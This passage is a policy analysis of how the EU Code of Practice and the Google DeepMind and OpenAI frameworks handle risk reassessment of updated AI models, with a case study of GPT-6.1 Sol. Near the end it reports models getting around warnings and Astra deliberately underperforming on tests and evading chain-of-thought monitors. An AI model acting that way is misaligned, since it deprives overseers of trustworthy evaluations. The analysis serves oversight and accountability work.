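A developer must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. This works much like Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, because it catches changes that nobody thought important at the time. It also requires another full assessment. The developer can skip the update in three cases:

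- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk.

The exception for an upcoming release is reasonable, since a report on a model that the new release will soon surpass would help few people. The code would be better if it said what happens when the new release is delayed.

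| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The developer makes a deliberate change that requires an updated report | It finishes the full assessment and the update before releasing the change |
| Other grounds emerge, such as a serious incident | It completes the update within a "reasonable" time after learning of them |
| The developer confirms an updated report | It gives the AI Office access within five business days |
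| The developer needs longer to hand over a report | It can take up to 15 business days more if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith |
| Evaluators test the model during a full assessment | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |

The rule on deliberate changes matters most for updates. It requires a developer to assess a materially riskier version before releasing it. But the developer has five business days after confirming the report to submit it, so the AI Office may first see it after customers have the new version. With the longer delay, the full report could arrive three or four weeks later, and the developer may have released another version by then.

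The 20-day figure is guidance on how much time evaluators need. It comes to four weeks, slightly longer than the average gap between Anthropic's launches in 2026. Testers who had less than a week, as some at OpenAI reportedly did in 2025, would have far less time than the code describes.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code allows a lighter process for a model that is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must either have completed the full process, with a Model Report that the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must know this model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

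A new model then qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer has looked for new ways in which the model could cause harm and foresees none that differ materially from those of the reference model.
2. The model's scores on relevant light benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
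3. The developer knows of no other difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies for a risk, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give outsiders free access for testing after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-month updates and the published summary of its report. The model still needs a full assessment before its first release, though that assessment is easier without outside evaluators.

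The benchmark condition is stricter than the companies' usual reasoning. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.6 Flash had no material gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the relevant domains, although Flash scored 21 points higher on a test of machine-learning engineering. That test looks relevant because, under the code, loss of control includes the risk that a model builds or improves AI systems by itself. To use the lighter path, Google DeepMind would have needed to argue that a 21-point rise was minor and left the risk unchanged, which would be hard. Nothing suggests that the company claimed this path for the model.

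The code also handles error better than the frameworks do. Developers must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model. Noisy tests should therefore make it harder to qualify, which gives developers a reason to run better ones.

A model that qualifies as similarly safe still goes through the full assessment, and it could then serve as the reference model for the next one. If each model is slightly stronger than the last, the gains could add up over several releases without any outside evaluation. The developer would still have to find the total risk acceptable each time, so the main loss is independent testing. The code could prevent this by requiring that outside evaluators have tested the reference model.

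If a reference model loses its status, for example because it turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. That is a long time, because the later model may have the same fault.

### An update with new tool access

Suppose a developer that has signed the code sells a model in Europe that was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. In its Model Report from March 2027, the developer accepts the model's cyber risk because the model passes 30% of the tasks on a hacking test, and the developer treats 50% as a sign of the next level of danger. The report lists a score above 40% as one condition that would undermine this reasoning. In May, the developer gives the model another 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning and builds a tool that lets it operate a customer's computer.

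1. Staff ask whether this is a new model. It isn't, because it comes from the same pre-training run. The extra training is about 3% of the original, but that figure doesn't excuse the developer from anything.
2. The developer's framework sets lighter tests at the end of each post-training phase and before any new tool. Staff run the hacking test with the tool attached, and the model passes 42% of the tasks.
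3. The score is above 40%, so a condition listed in the report has come about. Staff could have argued that 42% was still comfortably below 50%, but the developer gave up that argument when it wrote the condition down.
4. A full assessment begins on Monday 7 June. For cyber risk, the developer brings in outside evaluators, since a 12-point rise isn't a negligible margin. They have 20 business days, until Friday 2 July. Staff also look again at loss of control, because the model can now act on other people's machines.
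5. The model's biology scores haven't changed. If staff can't foresee that computer access would help anyone make a weapon, they can treat the update as similarly safe for that risk and reuse most of the March results.
6. The developer finds the risks acceptable with a new safeguard that makes the model ask before it installs software. It confirms the updated report, with a list of changes, on Monday 5 July and releases the update the next day.
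7. The AI Office must have access to the report by Monday 12 July, six days after the release. If it agrees to the longer delay, it gets an interim report at once and the full one by 26 July or, if the 15 days start only after the first five, by 2 August.

If the developer had added the tool without further training, the result might well have been the same, because new tools are one of the code's examples. The California act might not cover that change. If another company had bought access to the model and done the same extra training, it would have been far below the one-third limit and would not have become the model's developer under European law.

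Step 3 is the weak point. If the March report had said only that the justification would fail after "a significant increase in cyber capability", staff could have decided that 12 points wasn't significant and released the update in May. They would have needed reasonable grounds for that view, but the AI Office might not have looked at the decision for months.

### How Google's and OpenAI's rules compare

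Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework uses similar wording to the code, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the code, but neither company's rule is quite the same as the code's.

| | Code of Practice | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks | A material capability gain that the company believes could undermine that case | Nearly the same as the code |
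| Worse behaviour without more capability | An explicit example | Not covered | Not among the examples |
| New tools on unchanged weights | An explicit example | Not clearly covered | Covered if they materially increase risk |
| Regular check of the most capable models | An updated report every six months, with exceptions | No stated interval | A decision every six months on whether to update |

Google DeepMind's "could" is arguably more cautious than the code's wording, since staff need only think it possible that the case has weakened. But its test starts with a capability gain, which the code doesn't require. A regulator can also dispute whether a company had "reasonable grounds" more easily than it can dispute what the company believed. Google has signed the code, so it has promised to follow the code's test for models it sells in Europe. Its public framework may not contain everything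 it gives the AI Office.

OpenAI's trigger is much closer to the code's, but its exceptions are looser. Under the code, a developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. OpenAI says it won't consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't "materially" changed. It leaves out tendencies and means of acting, so a model that had become more deceptive or gained new tools might not get an updated report. The code also requires a developer to run lighter tests at its trigger points, whereas OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them.

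OpenAI doesn't give the time limits either, or say that it will finish the assessment before a deliberate change goes on sale. One reason may be that the document is only a public summary of its European framework, and the full version may be stricter. If so, OpenAI could easily copy the stricter wording into the summary, since a deadline isn't commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the code, and its board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. In principle, this gives the company a second board that could question an exemption. The framework doesn't specify whether the Irish directors hear about individual updates.

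### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the gap as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, and order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

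For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $150 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The fine would be for breaking the AI Act, since the code is voluntary. Signing the code doesn't guarantee immunity, because following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The information request may be the AI Office's most useful power for minor updates. The office could ask which lighter tests a company ran on a particular version, what the results were and who accepted them. Under the code, developers must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show those records to the office on request. A decision that an update left the justification intact should count as a key decision, though the code doesn't expressly say so. This is much better than in California, where a developer need not record why it published nothing.

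The AI Office can also compare the answers with the developer's Model Report, which must describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. If a company forecast modest gains in coding and then released a version that was far better at hacking, the AI Office would have good reason to ask whether the old justification still held.

No well-known enforcement case has involved a model update so far. The Commission's enforcement powers are only about four months old, and it has promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", so it will probably begin with questions rather than fines. The public may not hear about them, because the AI Office has to keep what companies send it confidential. Developers need to publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.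 The AI Office could therefore review an update carefully without customers or outside researchers seeing any evidence of it.

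## Checking a developer's decision from outside

With the help of published scores and version dates, an outsider can often work out whether an update needed a new risk assessment. Outsiders can rarely find out why the developer decided that it didn't, because the answer depends on internal comparisons that companies seldom publish and may not have written down.

### What is public

| Public record | What an outsider can learn from it | What is missing |
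|---|---|---|
| Release notes | When the developer changed a model, and roughly what for | How much retraining the developer did |
| System cards and addenda | Test results, and sometimes the reason for reusing earlier ones | Some versions sold under a similar name |
| Framework changelogs | When the rules changed | Changes the developer chose not to list |
| Dated model versions | Which release customers received | Which checkpoint the safety testers had |
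| Independent benchmarks | How far general ability has moved | Most dangerous skills |

System cards vary the most in usefulness. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 separates the tests that informed each capability rating from those reported only for information, so readers can see the basis for each rating. A card may also cover less than its title suggests. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking apparently did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

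Outsiders normally can't see the developer's own comparison of the two versions, the training done between them, or the name of the person who accepted the result. They also can't see any record of a decision that no assessment was needed. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its model cards explain its exemptions.

### The procedure

Someone who wants to judge an update can work through six steps:

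1. Identify the baseline. Find the model that the developer compares the update with, and the last model in the line that had a full assessment. These are often different models.
2. Find the rule in force on the release date. Use an archived copy of the framework if possible, since the current version may be newer than the release.
3. Look for a stated decision. It may be in a system card, an addendum to another model's card, or a sentence in the launch announcement.
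4. Compare independent scores for the update and each possible baseline. All the scores should come from the same edition of the same test.
5. Check which checkpoint the developer and any outside testers examined, and at what settings.
6. Write down what the public record can't settle, so that a missing document doesn't turn into an accusation or an acquittal.

Step 4 requires particular care with developers' own figures. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers shouldn't generally compare scores from older system cards directly with new ones. The difference between a July score and a September score could therefore reflect a change in the test. A table in which the developer reran the old model is much safer to use.

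### GPT-6.1 Sol

GPT-6.1 Sol is a good test case because it looks like a very small update. OpenAI released it on 29 September 2026, seven days after GPT-6 Sol.

#### The baseline

GPT-5.6 Sol is a better baseline than GPT-6 Sol for judging accumulated change in GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls the model "an upgrade to GPT‑6 Sol", but GPT-6 Sol was only a week old when GPT-6.1 Sol came out, so comparing the two would show little of that change. GPT-5.6 Sol is older, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rates it High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

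GPT-6 Astra is a third candidate. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly matching Astra, and had published an assessment of Astra less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

The name "GPT-6 Sol" also became ambiguous after the launch. On 7 October OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an update to both models. Comparisons from September therefore concern an older version of GPT-6 Sol than the one the document covers.

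#### The rule in force

OpenAI had announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, so an outsider can't assume that the 2025 rules still applied when GPT-6.1 Sol came out. They probably did, because on 27 October, four weeks after the release, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 version to explain OpenAI's thresholds.

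That version covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, however small the gain. OpenAI justified not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 by saying that it wasn't a frontier model, but it would struggle to say the same of GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft's catalogue entry for its customers, *gpt-6.1-sol*, describes the model as an "efficient frontier reasoning model". By OpenAI's own rules, GPT-6.1 Sol should have gone through the full suite of automated tests for dangerous capabilities.

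#### The stated decision

OpenAI's public safety claims at the launch were mostly about behaviour. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* quotes the company as saying that the model failed less often than GPT-6 Sol to respect explicit restrictions and to admit that a search tool was broken. OpenAI also saw no attempts to bypass an automated safety reviewer. These results are useful, especially as OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour the day before, but they don't show how much GPT-6.1 Sol could help an attacker. The newspaper doesn't report a Preparedness rating for the model.

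A later release gives some idea of how GPT-6.1 Sol should be rated. In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, rated it Critical for cybersecurity and kept the protections built for GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI still recommends GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra over Terra for the most complex coding tasks. If the weaker coding model is rated Critical, OpenAI would need a good explanation for giving GPT-6.1 Sol a lower rating, such as evidence that Sol's hacking skills lag well behind its coding skills.

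OpenAI documented Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so readers can tell from the title which earlier assessment is Terra's baseline.

#### The scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published its results on release day in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. The table shows the differences in points. In the last two rows, a lower score is better.

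| Measure | Change from GPT-6 Sol | Difference from GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (general ability) | +4 | −1 | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding Agent Index, maximum effort | +3 | −2 | Artificial Analysis |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | +7 | −2.1 | OpenAI |
| Failures in a computer-use safety test | −13.1 | +1.9 | OpenAI |
| Attempts to get around warnings | −40.9 | +6.1 | OpenAI |

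GPT-6.1 Sol is more capable and better behaved than GPT-6 Sol, but it is slightly less capable than Astra and behaves somewhat worse. It tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for Astra. OpenAI could therefore use Astra's assessment to argue that GPT-6.1 Sol adds little capability, but not that it is as safe as Astra.

The version numbers are misleading here too. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.1 Sol 5 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points above GPT-6 Sol, so the step from 5.6 to 6 added only about 1 point. Rounding makes these differences approximate, but the update to 6.1 clearly added more than the update to 6.

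Some individual gains were much larger than the index suggests. The model gained 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line problems. OpenAI reports that it also more than doubled GPT-6 Sol's score on a related test of scientific work. Skill at the command line is closer to hacking than most of what the index measures, so a reviewer should want to see the cyber tests. Part of the gain may come from the model working longer, since it used about 10–30% more output tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) than GPT-6 Sol.

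A capability score also leaves out price. GPT-6.1 Sol cost Artificial Analysis $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra, so a user with $100 can attempt about 139 tasks with Sol or 31 with Astra. An attacker who can keep trying after many failures may get more out of the cheaper model, unless OpenAI's safeguards stop the attempts.

#### The checkpoint and the settings

Microsoft lists the model as version 2026-09-29, which helps customers and researchers confirm which release they are testing. But this is the release date, so it doesn't identify the checkpoint that OpenAI's testers used. Press reports of the behaviour results give only the model's name.

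The release dates are more informative. The European code of practice treats 20 business days as an appropriate time for evaluators to test a model in a full assessment. If outside experts had that long with GPT-6.1 Sol, they must have started about three weeks before GPT-6 Sol went on sale, probably with an unfinished version. Otherwise they had less time, or OpenAI relied on tests of another model. Any of these could be defensible, but a reader would need to know which one happened.

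Reasoning settings also matter. OpenAI measured the August versions of GPT-5.6 at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on their capabilities. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher on Artificial Analysis's coding index at the second-highest setting than at maximum, and at that lower setting it beat Astra by a point. If OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Sol only at maximum, it may have slightly underestimated the model. Testing both settings would be an easy fix.

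#### What remains unknown

An outsider can be fairly confident that GPT-6.1 Sol was not a minor update. OpenAI described "substantial improvements" over GPT-6 Sol, and independent scores support that description. Exempting the model from testing would have been a mistake under the framework, though reusing Astra's safeguards would be reasonable if OpenAI applied them in full.

It would still take inside information to establish which model OpenAI staff used as the baseline for dangerous capabilities and whether the Safety Advisory Group considered the release. It would also help to know whether the released model can, like Astra, deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, because a low score from such a model is weaker evidence that an update is harmless. Astra could do this when told to evade the monitors that read its chain of thought, or written reasoning. OpenAI found that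 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning.

### Which outside checks reach an exemption

Watchdog trackers are the most accessible check. ConductAtlas saves copies of company policies, which helps with step 2 because a company's changelog can omit important changes, as OpenAI's did in 2025. METR's comparisons of frameworks serve a similar purpose. But trackers rely on published text, so if a developer exempts an update and publishes nothing, they can record only the release.

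Independent benchmarks can reveal a worrying change even when the developer says nothing, and they are starting to test skills closer to dangerous ones. The day before GPT-6.1 Sol came out, Artificial Analysis launched a Cyber Index that measures how well agents find and fix software flaws. Finding flaws is useful to attackers too, so a sharp rise on that index after a supposedly minor update would be a good reason to ask questions.

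Governments have tested some models before release. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-vetted partners for about two weeks, during which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated it. This was voluntary. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", and OpenAI said it didn't want such vetting to become the long-term default. The arrangement covers only what a company brings to the government, so an exempt update could easily go unevaluated. A two-week preview would also have been long for GPT-6 Sol, which was the latest Sol model for about a week.

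Outside evaluators embedded in the companies could see much more. Amodei proposed this arrangement in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment. METR's work with Anthropic's internal data suggests how useful this could be, since it covered unreleased models. Whether embedded evaluators can check exemptions depends on their terms of access. If they see only finished risk assessments, they will miss every update that didn't get one. They need a list of all releases and the right to choose which to examine.

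Checking even a small sample of exempted updates would help. Suppose a company exempts 50 updates in a year, 5 of them wrongly. An evaluator who examines 5 at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the wrong exemptions. With 10, the chance is 69%. The evaluator could do better by choosing the updates with the biggest jumps on independent benchmarks.

Audits are less likely to examine individual decisions. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will have the same trouble with vague rules as Anthropic's existing outside reviewer. California's auditor registry could make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't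 by itself give anyone access to a company's records.

Timing also limits audits. An auditor who comes once a year may not examine GPT-6.1 Sol until long after a successor has replaced it. The audit can still improve the developer's next decision, and the prospect of it may make staff more careful, but it won't protect people who used the model in the meantime.

### Making the decision checkable

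Several changes would let outsiders check an exemption without trusting the company's account of it. Versions of some of these changes already appear in draft frameworks, company practice or abandoned rules.

#### Criteria fixed in advance

METR's example framework, which specifies in advance when tests are due, is a good starting point. If a company adopted a similar framework and added score limits, outsiders could check test results against those limits. For example, if the limit had been a 10-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6.1 Sol's 12-point gain would have required a full assessment, whatever staff thought of it.

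This would mainly take staff time for testing, and committing to a number would add legal risk. The best objection is that benchmarks go out of date. OpenAI's warning about comparing old and new scores shows how quickly this happens, and a company tied to an obsolete test might miss the danger that matters. Whenever it switches tests, the company could run the old and new ones on the same baseline and publish both results. That would preserve the comparison, though it wouldn't help with a risk that neither test measures.

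#### A notice for every exempted update

A notice could state the baseline, the rule that applied, the tests that staff ran and the reason they did no further testing. Google DeepMind's recent Flash model cards contain much of this. OpenAI published a seven-point safety summary for Astra on launch day, and a notice for a small update could be much shorter.

Each notice might take a few hours if staff have already made the comparison. If they haven't, writing the notice would force them to, which is most of the benefit. But at its pace in early 2026, OpenAI would publish about 50 notices a year, so it is fair to worry that staff would fill them with stock phrases and nobody would read them. Requiring actual scores would make stock phrases harder to use, and trackers could collect the notices in a searchable list. Companies could also skip notices for changes such as a new default tone, provided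 that they had added no training, tools or thinking time.

Security is a weaker objection. A notice doesn't need to describe how to attack a model, and a company could give its exact scores on weapons tests to a regulator instead of publishing them.

#### A limit on accumulated change

This proposal would require a developer to run a full assessment once a model scored a set amount above the last fully assessed one. Suppose the limit were 5 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the baseline were GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol, at about +1, would be exempt, and GPT-6.1 Sol, at +5, would need an assessment 82 days after the baseline's system card. If the developer measured from the previous release instead, GPT-6.1 Sol's gain would be 4 points and no assessment would be due.

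This proposal would take the most work of the three, because each full assessment can take specialists several weeks. The best objection is that this would sometimes waste their time. OpenAI had already assessed Astra, a more capable model, so a full study of what GPT-6.1 Sol could do for an attacker might have added little. A sensible exception would let a developer reuse a stronger model's capability results if it kept the same safeguards and ran new behaviour tests. The new tests would be needed because GPT-6.1 Sol behaved worse than Astra, which the reused results would not show.

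The developer would also have to choose the measure, and could choose one that changes slowly. An outside body could choose it instead, perhaps the kind of third party Anthropic has suggested for judging risk analyses. But it would be hard to find enough people who understand the tests and don't depend on the companies for work.
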